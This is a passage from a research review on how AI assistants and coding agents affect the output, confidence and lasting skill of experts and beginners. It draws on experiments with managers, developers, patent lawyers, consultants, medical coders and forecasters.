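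Some of that extra optimism was justified for people who used ordinary chat, because their plans were slightly better, but people who used Aristotle did not produce better plans on average. The two raters also estimated each plan's chance of success, which provides a rough check. With chat, the raters' estimates rose by 6 points more than for people who worked alone, while the participants' own rose by under 2. With Aristotle, the raters' estimates did not rise, while the participants' rose by 3.

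The paper's abstract describes experienced managers as improving "without confidence inflation", but their confidence in their plans did rise with Aristotle, by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, which was more than the average for all users. Their self-reported tendency to trust AI recommendations did not clearly rise. Their added confidence may well have been justified, since their plans got better. But the contrast with people who held doctorates is less clear than it appears. People with doctorates raised their estimates of success by about 8 points and experienced managers by 4, while the raters scored both groups' plans roughly 5 points higher, an increase that chance could explain in either case. On the seven-point question about confidence, people with doctorates hardly changed.

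Unearned confidence is especially harmful in forecasts, because most strategic decisions depend on them. In a 2025 experiment, executives who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts than executives who talked to their peers. Research on the models' own forecasts suggests a possible reason. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict short-term share returns from past returns and price charts. Individual shares tend to reverse after a rise or a fall, but the models predicted that the recent trend would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall, and their ranges for likely outcomes were too narrow.

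People also make the first of these mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that the models, like humans, extrapolated more strongly when a series was less persistent, and that the tendency was hard to remove. An adviser who shares the executive's bias can't correct it, and the adviser's agreement will probably make her surer of a mistaken forecast. A colleague who remembers the last time the market turned might raise a doubt. The assistant at Procter & Gamble could partly replace a colleague, but only on product ideas, where a hopeful tone does less damage than in a forecast.

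Polished writing adds to the problem, as the consultants' persuasive wrong answers on the brand problem showed.

### Judgement and the need for suggestions

The estimates suggest that the strong Kenyan owners gained more than the weak ones, the opposite of what we would expect if accumulated judgement made open-ended suggestions worthless. The strong owners probably found a few suggestions that were better than their own plans. These could be as simple as a source of power during blackouts.

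The weak owners' losses mean that either the suggestions they carried out were on balance worse than their existing practice, or they carried them out poorly. A beginner has the most to gain from a better idea, but is also the least likely to find it when nothing distinguishes it from the worse ones on the list.

The managers' results agree with this in part. Those with ten or more years in management gained about as much from ordinary chat as everyone else, and possibly more from the structured system, so long experience doesn't seem to remove the need for help. Judgement doesn't seem to be the only thing that makes suggestions useful either, since the less experienced managers also wrote better plans with chat. The two experiments' results may differ because the researchers measured different outcomes. A manager whose chatbot produces a sensible plan gets a higher mark even if she couldn't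 have told it from a foolish one, whereas a shopkeeper makes more profit only if the plan suits his shop and he can carry it out. AI could therefore narrow the gap in the quality of written strategy while widening the gap in how businesses perform.

These studies don't test the strongest form of the argument. Few of the Kenyan owners had been in business for long, and the managers were planning a start-up in an industry that most of them probably didn't know. Neither group had anything like the feedback that the director of forty shops has had on where to open new ones. The managers were more like that director considering a move into Brazil.

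The two experiments used GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in late 2024, and better models have since replaced both. A better model may leave out the worst suggestions, which would help poor choosers most. In the invented example at the start of this section, replacing the price cut with something harmless turns the first shopkeeper's 6% loss into a 4% gain and halves the gap between the two shopkeepers, from 16 points to 8. But whether a price cut is harmful depends on the shop's margin and on whether its customers would have come anyway. A model can take these into account only if the owner knows them and thinks to type them in, as the fast-food owner did and the milk seller mostly did not.

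## Delegating and checking work: evidence from software development

The Kenyan owners had to carry out the assistant's advice themselves, whereas an AI agent does much of the work for its user. The user describes a task, and the agent works through the steps, such as editing files, running programs or analysing a spreadsheet. The user then checks the result and either accepts it or tells the agent what to fix.

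Expertise can help a person describe the task more precisely, judge which parts are safe to hand over, and notice when the result is wrong. But an expert could also have done the work quickly herself, so the agent can save her less time.

Software development offers the most evidence on how these two effects balance. Programmers took up AI early, their work leaves detailed records, and they can often test whether code works. Their tools have also changed quickly, from software that finishes a line of code to agents that write whole programs.

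### Finishing a programmer's code

The first version of GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed, and she could accept or ignore them. This is bounded assistance, like the replies that the support assistants suggested. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three experiments from 2022 and 2023, in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers Copilot earlier than others. Across all 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26% more pull requests a week. A pull request is code that a developer submits for colleagues to review, so the number of pull requests is a rough count of finished tasks.

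The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 6% to 46%. Many developers ignored the invitation, and at Microsoft fewer than 9% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference between invited and uninvited developers to estimate the effect on people who used the tool.

Only Microsoft recorded how long its developers had worked there. Those with less than the median time at the company, which was between two and four years, raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure. Longer-serving developers raised theirs by 8% to 13%. These figures suggest that newer developers gained more, but chance could explain the difference on every measure (p = 0.21 to 0.28). The gap is clearer among all developers who received an invitation, whether or not they used Copilot. In this group, newer developers completed 15% more pull requests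 and longer-serving ones 5% fewer. The gap is partly due to more of the newer developers taking up the tool.

### Slower on familiar code

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested more capable tools on 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source programs (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They had worked on their program for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so splitting work into smaller pieces could not make AI seem to raise output.

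Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They were good at predicting which tasks would take longest but wrong about whether AI was speeding them up, an example of what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise.

The researchers looked for reasons in screen recordings, interviews and the developers' ratings of each task. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer, who maintained a specialised part of a program, said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Developers found AI more useful on unfamiliar work. One developer setting up a feature he had never used before estimated that he would have needed three more hours without AI.

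The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, a developer might know that an odd-looking line has to stay because some users still depend on an old version.

Checking took time too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's proposals. Three-quarters said they read every line it wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. On the tasks with usable recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing, cleaning up and waiting would take about 15 minutes, not counting the time spent writing instructions. AI reduced the time developers spent writing code and looking things up, but not by enough to offset the time it added.

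Becker and colleagues call their evidence on causes speculative because 246 tasks are too few to test so many explanations. All 16 developers were experienced, so the trial can't show whether beginners would have gained more. Its best evidence on expertise compares the same developers on more and less familiar work, and suggests that AI helped so little because of their domain expertise rather than their years in the job.

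### What the follow-up changed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Either result could be due to chance. For the returning developers, the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, describes their result as essentially unchanged from the first trial, but in that trial developers took longer with AI.

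METR warns that its new data are unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip ruled out AI. One avoided any task that he expected to take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The experiment therefore lost the people and tasks that AI was most likely to help, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

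The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and no longer supports the claim that AI slows experienced developers down. The refusal of some developers to give up AI is some evidence against that claim, since the participants had a median of ten years' experience. It is weak evidence, though, because developers in the first trial also felt faster while they were working more slowly.

### The cost of checking

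Handing work to an agent saves time only if describing the task, checking the result and redoing failed work takes less time than doing the job oneself. On average:

Time with the agent = f + (1 − p) × d × t

Here f is the time spent describing the task and checking the result, and t is the time the person would need to do the task alone. The chance that the agent's work is sound is p, and d is the chance that the person notices when it isn't. If she notices a flaw, she does the task herself.

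In the example below, which uses made-up figures, an expert needs 30 minutes alone and a novice needs 120. Describing and checking take the expert 18 minutes and the novice 40. The expert notices 90% of flawed results and the novice 30%.

| Chance that the agent's work is sound | Expert's time | Expert's undetected flaws | Novice's time | Novice's undetected flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31.5 minutes | 5% of tasks | 58 minutes | 35% of tasks |
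| 80% | 23.4 minutes | 2% of tasks | 47.2 minutes | 14% of tasks |

The expert is slightly slower with the less reliable agent than alone, as the developers in METR's first trial were, but she saves more than six minutes with the better one. The novice saves over an hour with either agent but hands in flawed work far more often. A manager who measured only time would conclude that the tool helps the novice most.

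Somebody usually finds those flaws later, often a senior colleague, since senior developers review much of the code that others submit. A study that measures each person's output separately will count the novice's extra code as a gain and miss the hours the reviewer spends on it.

Large datasets suggest that this burden is considerable. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Combined, code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work unattended raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but the number of new software versions released by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the steps people still do, such as reviewing code, limit the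 gain in releases. Developers who had been less active gained most in code changes, which again looks like levelling at the code-writing stage.

*Vibe Coding* cites records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request all grew several times faster. The records don't come from a randomised experiment, so other changes in the same period may explain part of the pattern.

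### Directing agents

Senior people may gain an advantage if reviewing code and breaking up tasks become a larger part of the job. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company made two coding agents widely available in January 2026. Early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests over the next four months than expected from a comparison with non-adopters.

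The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with and without an agent. Engineers with 5 to 15 years at the company completed about 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days. Newer and longer-serving engineers both gained more. The newest hires' very large gain may be partly ordinary progress in a new job, although the researchers left out anyone with under six months' service. Junior engineers and senior managers also gained more than engineers in the middle ranks. A study that only split staff into "junior" and "senior" could miss the smaller gains in the middle.

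In a survey, one engineer said that agents suit senior developers, who can divide a job into small pieces and judge each result, but doubted that juniors could do this as well. A principal-level engineer described sending an agent five to ten clarifying messages per task and waiting 10 to 15 minutes for each answer. The delay didn't matter much, because he could read design documents or attend meetings in the meantime.

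These comments come from people who had attended an internal event about the tools, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns one of the two agents. Engineers may also have used agents most in weeks when their work was easier. Merged pull requests can also vary widely in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers to try to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked, because the two can differ if AI changes which tasks people take on.

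In a study of a popular coding tool, less experienced people accepted more of its code completions, but more experienced people accepted more of its agent's code. According to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary, 6.6 more years of experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate. LeadDev reports that experienced users also asked the agent for plans and explanations more often. They may have got better code because they gave better instructions, but they may also have given the agent different work, and acceptance rates don't measure how much the code helped.

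### Expertise in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on directing agents. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

Anthropic had a Claude model read each transcript and rate the person's expertise in that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, rather than asking users about their experience. The model considered how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. An experienced engineer asking a first question about a new programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never programmed would count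 as an expert if she told the agent exactly which rules an accounting script had to follow and caught the case it got wrong.

The model also judged whether each person had achieved their aim. A success counted as "verified" only if the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Anthropic adjusted the results to compare people who did similar work of similar estimated value in the same month.

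| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| At least partial success after something went wrong | 60% | 80% to 81% |
| Gave up after something went wrong, with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% |

Part of experts' advantage therefore seems to be knowing what to do when the agent gets stuck. Each instruction from an expert also led the agent to take about twelve actions, compared with five for each instruction from a novice.

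A programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

Intermediate users did nearly as well as experts, and Anthropic concludes that a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit. Intermediates already reached 91% on partial success, which left experts little room to do better, but that can't explain the small gap in verified success. Tests may be part of the reason that gap is small, because once a person knows enough to have the agent test its code, the tests catch many of the errors that only deep knowledge would otherwise reveal.

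Nobody in the data worked without the agent, so these results measure how well people do with it and don't show that experts gain more from it. An expert who succeeds a third of the time with Claude Code might have finished many of the same tasks alone, while a novice who succeeds 15% of the time might have finished almost none.

Another problem with the ratings is that the same transcript provides the measures of both expertise and success, so the two can rise together for reasons unrelated to skill. For example, a user who tells the agent to run a test may be rated more expert for asking, and the passed test then counts as evidence of success. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and could not see whether anyone went on to use the resulting code. The wide gap between novices and everyone else on several measures is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

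### A model that predicted its own rule

Ma and colleagues studied a task whose results couldn't be checked with a simple test. They gave all 20 professionals the same agent and half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a hiring assessment that gave applicants several days. The dataset described how employees worked but, as the instructions stated, didn't record who had left.

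A model can't learn to predict departures without examples of people who left, so participants had to invent a substitute for that data. The agent's usual solution contained a serious error called label leakage. For example, it might label anyone who works short hours and attends few meetings as having left, then train a model to predict those labels from hours and meetings. The model would only be relearning the agent's own rule, so its accuracy of more than 90% on those labels would not show whether it can predict who will actually resign.

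Fifteen people built a model. Eleven of the models contained this error, and none of the people who built those eleven noticed it. They were four of the six experts who built a model and seven of the nine novices. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

Experts more often explored the data first, divided the task into steps and questioned the agent's choices, while novices more often pasted in the whole brief and accepted its output. Half the novices finished with a complete, working analysis, compared with two of the eight experts. The experts' work scored somewhat higher for validity, 59% against 50%, but chance could easily explain that difference. Experts understood their own work much better, scoring 51% against 22% on questions about what they had built.

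Some experts gave up this advantage. One split the work among three agents, did not look at what they were doing, ran out of time to review the result, and scored zero for understanding. A novice designer who sent only two prompts finished everything but couldn't explain how the model worked. The designer had used the second prompt to ask the agent whether the work met all the requirements, but that check did not reveal the leak.

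Participants then reviewed, without AI, a different analysis in which the researchers had planted errors. About 70% noticed that the analysis had wrongly left out people who didn't use the software in question, which the text stated openly. Nobody noticed that the text described a correlation of almost zero as meaningfully negative, an error they could catch only by comparing the text with the numbers.

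The 30-minute limit put careful workers at a disadvantage, and the experts might have finished and checked their work if they had had more time. The study also can't show whether the agent improved anyone's analysis, because nobody did the main task without it.

### From code to strategy

Strategy has no equivalent of a test suite that shows within minutes whether an answer is right. In that respect, it is more like the employee-departure task than like most programming.

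Unwritten knowledge should also matter outside software development. The AI in METR's first trial had no information about why an odd line of code had to stay, and an agent that drafts a company's plan will have no information that a key supplier is close to bankruptcy or that the board rejected a similar plan last year. An experienced director can supply these facts, as the Kenyan fast-food owner did, so she may get a better plan from the same agent than a newcomer would. She will also spend time writing them down and checking that the plan accounts for them.

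Errors like label leakage should carry over too. Suppose an agent prepares a case for selling in Brazil and assumes that customers there will buy as often as customers at home. Its forecast will then show healthy demand only because of that assumption, and the summary will look like a finished analysis that supports the plan. To find the problem, a reader has to trace the main figures back to their sources, and Ma and colleagues' results suggest that experience alone won't make her do it.

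The small gap between intermediate and expert users of Claude Code is much less likely to carry over to strategy, because tests did some of the checking in those sessions. In strategy, users have to rely more on their own judgement to check the work. This could make deep expertise more valuable if the expert's judgement is sound, which long experience in strategy doesn't guarantee.

The findings about speed should not carry over either, because an extra afternoon matters little in a decision that takes months. An undetected error can matter a great deal because a signed ten-year lease is hard to undo, whereas programmers can often restore the previous version of their code.

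Some parts of a strategic decision can still be checked much as code can. An agent can collect competitors' prices, work out how many sales a new shop needs to cover its rent, or find the licences that a country requires, and a person can compare each answer with a source. The evidence from software applies most directly to these parts, which are also the safest for an experienced person to hand over.

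## What remains when the tool is taken away

An experienced professional directing an agent can supply missing facts and notice false assumptions in its plan partly because she has done such work herself for years. A beginner who uses an assistant from the first day may not develop the same ability. Most experiments in which beginners gain more than experienced workers can't show whether this happens, because they measure work done with the tool.

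Assisted performance is how well a person does with the tool, and retained skill is how well they do alone afterwards. Because people improve with practice anyway, a person has gained retained skill from the tool only if they do better alone than a similar person who never had it. The scores below are invented.

| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, at the start | 50 | 80 |
| With the tool, at the start | 70 | 85 |
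| Alone, after a year of work with the tool | 55 | 84 |
| Alone, after a year of work without it | 60 | 81 |

Suppose an AI tool initially adds 20 points to a junior professional's score and 5 to a senior's, narrowing the gap between them. A year later, the junior scores 5 points higher without the tool than she did at the start, and her employer may credit the tool. But a year of ordinary work would have added 10 points, so she is 5 points less skilled than she would have been if she had never used it. The senior is 3 points more skilled than she would have been. So although the junior gained more while using the tool, only the senior became more skilled because of it.

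If the tool is always available, this may not matter for bounded tasks. A support agent who can click on a good reply hardly needs to remember it, although some agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study kept part of their speed when the assistant failed. Open-ended work is different because the person still has to choose. The Kenyan milk seller had the assistant throughout but still picked products that customers didn't want. Judgement limits what people get from an assistant even while they are using it, and a better assistant only partly makes up for failing to develop that judgement.

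### Three months with patent lawyers

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, measured both assisted performance and retained skill in the same group of lawyers who draft patents. The central part of a patent is its claims, the sentences that define what it protects. One careless word in a claim can shrink that protection, and lawyers usually need years of supervised practice to write claims that hold up in court.

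A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), describes the trial. The researchers approached 24 law firms that regularly do patent work for Google, and 11 took part. They randomly assigned 90 lawyers to use InFlow, an AI writing tool that Google had not released, and 43 to use their usual legal software. InFlow could rewrite a sentence, add a passage, comment on a draft as an editor or a specialist might, and look for inconsistencies.

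About 10 days into the trial, and again at about 90, everyone drafted parts of a patent for a fictional invention from the inventor's notes and drawings. Lawyers in the AI group could use InFlow for these drafts. At 90 days everyone also reviewed a badly flawed draft without access to AI. They corrected its title, background, summary and claims, and wrote five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses. The review included finding what patent lawyers call "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that needlessly narrow a claim. Two lawyers from an independent firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

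| Test | Could the AI group use the tool? | Effect of having had the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, about day 10 | Yes | +0.34 standard deviations |
| Drafting, about day 90 | Yes | +0.38 |
| Review, about day 90, seniors | No | +0.45 |
| Review, about day 90, juniors | No | No average gain |

On the drafts, juniors gained more than seniors (lawyers with at least seven years' experience), just as novices gained more in customer support. On the review, only the seniors were ahead of similar lawyers who had worked without the tool. Over the three months, the tool therefore narrowed the gap in assisted performance and, on these estimates, widened the gap in skill. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in written answers that Lichtenberg (2026) quotes in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*.

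The juniors' average also doesn't show the spread in their scores. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by two of the researchers, describes more high scores and more low scores among juniors who had used the tool. Some of them may have learned a good deal while others fell behind.

### How much the patent trial can support

Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished all the tasks, including 62 of 90 with the tool (69%) and 29 of 43 without it (67%). These similar rates make it less likely that dropout created the results, although the lawyers who stayed may still have differed between the groups in ways that affected their scores.

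The number of juniors is a bigger problem. Only 24 of them did the review, and 7 of those were in the control group. By a rough calculation, the difference between an average from 17 people and an average from 7 could easily be wrong by 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the juniors may have gained as much skill as the seniors, or lost as much. The difference between the seniors' gain of 0.45 and no gain is also smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.5. Adjusting for lawyers' firms and backgrounds may have made the researchers' estimates somewhat more precise, but no adjustment can do much about a control group of seven. The wider spread in the juniors' scores is also weak evidence, because seven people are too few to estimate reliably how much juniors' scores normally vary.

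The seniors' gain is better supported, with 67 people, but by the same calculation it could still plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly a full standard deviation. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the plan Autor (2025) registered, allowed for up to 350 participants, which would have given much clearer answers.

The patent trial also gave no sign that InFlow eroded juniors' skill on average. Those who had used it for three months reviewed the flawed draft about as well as those who hadn't. In the invented table above, the junior loses skill by using the tool. The trial fits a milder version, in which her drafts improve but she learns only what she would have learned anyway.

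Autor explains the seniors' gain by arguing that only people who already had "foundational mental models" could improve their underlying skills. An experienced lawyer can compare a suggested claim with hundreds she has written, and the differences may teach her something. A junior has less to compare it with. The review scores fit this explanation but don't show how the seniors improved. The flawed draft that everyone reviewed was written by AI, and the lawyers with InFlow had just spent three months reading AI-written text. Some of what the seniors learned may therefore have been where such text tends to go wrong, which is a useful skill but narrower than better judgement about patents in general.

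Google made the tool, paid for the study and employed six of its seven authors, and the participating firms do business with Google. This conflict of interest is more of a worry for the drafting results than for the finding that juniors learned nothing, which a company that sells AI has little reason to want.

### Consultants who did a data scientist's work

Juniors in the patent trial were at least practising their own profession. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested people on work outside their profession. In spring 2024 they gave randomly chosen consultants at the Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT and a short training session. A control group learned to use Google and sites where programmers answer one another's questions. Each person then did two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes for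 each:

- cleaning two datasets and answering questions about them in the programming language Python
- checking statistical advice of the kind an AI model might give
- predicting the results of international football matches and judging whether the predictions were reliable enough to invest on

The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help but would get the answer wrong if a person just gave it the question. They compared the consultants with 44 of the firm's data scientists, who did the same tasks without AI.

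Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. According to *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, they were still 14 points below the data scientists on coding and 12 below on statistics, and further behind on prediction. The gains on coding and statistics were largest for people who had hardly coded before, so here too AI levelled performance while people were using it. Consultants already comfortable with coding came within 5 points of the data scientists on both tasks.

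Afterwards everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used it had just produced much better work than the control group on the same problems, but Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that they did better on the questions. The result shows that people can produce much better work with an AI model's help without measurably learning more about the subject. It doesn't show that people can't learn a new field this way, because three hours is a short time to learn data science and the control group had been practising too.

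The researchers also asked people, before and after the tasks, how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. They had expected practice to make the ChatGPT users better at this, but these users ended up worse at it than the control group and too confident in the model. People who want to hand work to an AI system need to know where it fails, and a few hours of successful use seem to have made these consultants worse at judging that. The study used GPT-4 in 2024. Newer models have different limits, but users still have to learn where each one fails.

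About half of the 986 consultants who signed up did not finish both tasks. Consultants in the ChatGPT group were slightly more likely to finish, but the difference could be due to chance, and the main results held when the researchers accounted for it.

### Part of a gain that lasted

Cruces and colleagues' experiment in Argentina seems to show the opposite, since the less educated participants kept a small benefit on questions they answered without the assistant. While participants had the assistant, the less educated trailed the more educated by 0.14 standard deviations, down from 0.55. Afterwards, among those who had used it, the less educated trailed by 0.20.

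The follow-up, however, was an easy test of lasting skill. Participants had spent about ten minutes writing to an imaginary boss about a problem in a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. As soon as they finished, the boss asked them for the root cause, and they answered two multiple-choice questions about the same case. The whole benefit came from the root-cause question. Someone who had read the assistant's diagnosis a few minutes earlier could repeat it without being any better at diagnosing the next business. Cruces and colleagues call the effect "carry-over" and avoid the word "learning", because nobody had to solve a new problem.

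Their data are more informative about which users retained some benefit. The researchers divided people with the assistant by how much of the task they asked it to help with and by how long they spent. Heavy users did well on the task whether they worked quickly or slowly, so a manager could not have told the two groups apart from their written answers alone. On the follow-up, however, the slower group scored 0.73 standard deviations above people who had asked for little help and worked quickly, while the faster group scored only 0.07 above them.

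People chose how long to spend, so those who took their time may already have been more diligent or more interested. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for education, age and work experience, but they couldn't adjust for diligence. People who took their time and asked for little help also did well on the follow-up, which suggests that effort mattered more than the assistant. If junior patent lawyers differed in the same way, with some working through the tool's suggestions and others accepting them, that would produce roughly the split that seems to appear in their scores.

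Another trial with lawyers in training had a more hopeful result. Four University of Minnesota professors randomly assigned about 100 law students to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start of a legal assignment or only to edit the finished work, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Students who used it early did better later, even without AI, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four. The trial had no comparison group without AI, but it suggests that beginners can keep some benefit, depending on what they use the model for.

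### When to count a beginner's gain as lasting

The experiments differ in how long people used the tool and in how far the unaided test was from what they had just done.

| Study | Time with the tool | Test without AI | Result for the less skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Three months | Correct a new, flawed patent draft | No average gain, but very few juniors |
| Wiles and colleagues | Two tasks of up to 90 minutes | Technical questions on similar topics | No measurable gain |
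| Cruces and colleagues | About ten minutes | Questions on the same problem, minutes later | +0.17 standard deviations |

The clearest gain was on the test closest to the original task, and there was no gain on either test that asked people to apply their knowledge to something new. With three studies, this could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if beginners mostly remember the tool's answers and seldom learn the reasoning behind them.

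The studies also differed in who counted as less skilled. The junior lawyers had few years in their profession, while the consultants were new only to data science. The less educated Argentinians had worked for ten years on average, so they were not novices by experience, and their small lasting gain is weak evidence about how a newcomer to a job would learn.

The lawyers' drafts were better whether or not anyone learned from them, so a firm that needs drafts benefits for as long as it keeps the tool. The firm should not also assume that a junior who now writes like a senior can review like one. Reviewing is closer to strategic work than drafting is, because the reviewer has to notice what is wrong with a fluent document without being given a list of its faults. On the present evidence, a beginner's gain in reviewing ability should count as zero until somebody has tested it without the tool.

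The seniors in the patent trial had all begun their careers by about 2019, several years before ChatGPT, and had learned to judge claims by writing them themselves. Juniors who start out with AI may not learn from it as those seniors did, even after seven years of experience. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that a three-month trial can't establish effects over a career. Nobody has yet followed lawyers who drafted with AI from their first week until they were senior enough to review other people's work.

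## Who adopts the tools, and why experienced people hold back

The senior lawyers in the patent trial improved their own skills while working with an AI tool for three months, but professionals who never use such a tool get nothing from it. Experienced staff may show little benefit from AI either because they gain less when they use it or because they use it less. People often merge these two explanations.

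### Low use and low gain

Suppose a firm gives everyone a tool and measures how much working time each group saves. The table uses invented numbers to show two kinds of senior staff.

| Group | Share who use the tool | Time saved by each user | Average time saved by everyone with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Seniors who rarely use it | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Seniors who use it but gain little | 80% | 2.5% | 2% |

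Both groups of seniors save 2% on average, a quarter of what the juniors save. One group rarely uses the tool but saves as much as the juniors each time it does. The other saves less each time and already uses the tool as often as the juniors, so persuading this group to use it more would achieve little.

Dividing the average saving by the share of people who use the tool gives the saving per user. Among seniors, 20% use the tool and the average saving is 2%, so each user saves 10%. The 26% estimate for GitHub Copilot came from a similar adjustment. But this calculation doesn't show how much the other 80% of seniors would save. They might also save 10%, or they might not use the tool because it would save them nothing.

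A person can also open the tool and then disregard its suggestions. She counts as a user but gains little or nothing.

### Task experience and seniority among medical coders

Medical coders read patients' charts and translate the diagnoses and treatments into standard codes. Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2019), in *Friend or Foe?*, describe an AI tool they built for this work and tested on coders at a publicly traded company. They separated how much of this task a coder had done from how senior the coder was, two kinds of experience that usually grow together.

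Coders with more experience of the task gained more from AI, but senior coders gained less than junior ones. A study that recorded only years of work would mix these two effects and might find no effect, because longer-serving coders have usually coded more charts and also hold more senior positions.

Wang and colleagues traced the seniors' smaller gain to lower trust in AI rather than to seniority itself. They think the seniors' broader responsibilities probably caused the distrust. Seniors may worry more about a tool's errors because they answer for other people's mistakes. They may also handle the hardest charts and so see the tool fail more often than juniors do, in which case their distrust would be partly justified for those charts.

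Trust is a less certain explanation than the gap itself, because senior and junior coders differ in many other ways. The study predates ChatGPT by three years and concerns codes that a coder can check against a chart. The company Inovalon funded it, according to the version of *Friend or Foe?* in *Management Science*. The study is still the most direct evidence that experience can raise and lower the gain from AI at the same time.

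### Forecasters who ignored the advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how much people let advice change their minds. Participants made an estimate, saw advice and then estimated again. Someone who first says 40%, sees advice of 20% and settles on 30% has moved halfway toward the advice, so her "weight on advice" is 50%.

In one experiment, researchers compared 70 US national-security professionals with 301 people recruited online. Everyone guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and forecast three events. They all saw the same advice, which was averaged from many people's estimates, but the researchers told some that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm.

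The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30% typical in such experiments. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced lawyers were also less willing than law students to take advice when estimating verdicts. The professionals therefore seem to have discounted all advice because they trusted their own judgment too much, not because they distrusted machines.

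The professionals and the online participants forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as human. When it was labelled as an algorithm's, the online participants were more accurate, and Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate.

Some of the advice was poor, which weakens that conclusion. The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

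| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 battery cars in 2016 | 20% likely | No, it sold 76,230 | 0.08 |
| Britain formally starts to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% likely | Yes | 0.42 |
| A North American or EU government imposes sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016 | 12% likely | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |

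Anyone who copied all three forecasts would have averaged 0.68, which is worse than answering 50% every time. On the sanctions question, people who started above 12% did better by keeping their forecast. The professionals may have lost accuracy on the other two questions, or their first forecasts may have been worse. Logg and colleagues compare the groups with each other, which can't show which explanation is right. Three events are also too few to judge the advice or the forecasters, since events sensibly forecast at 12% still happen about one time in eight.

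### When ignoring advice is sound

Discounting advice is a mistake only if the advice is good enough to deserve more weight. For a numerical estimate, there is a formula for how far to move. If a person's errors and the adviser's errors are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, then:

Best weight on advice = (own error)² ÷ ((own error)² + (adviser's error)²)

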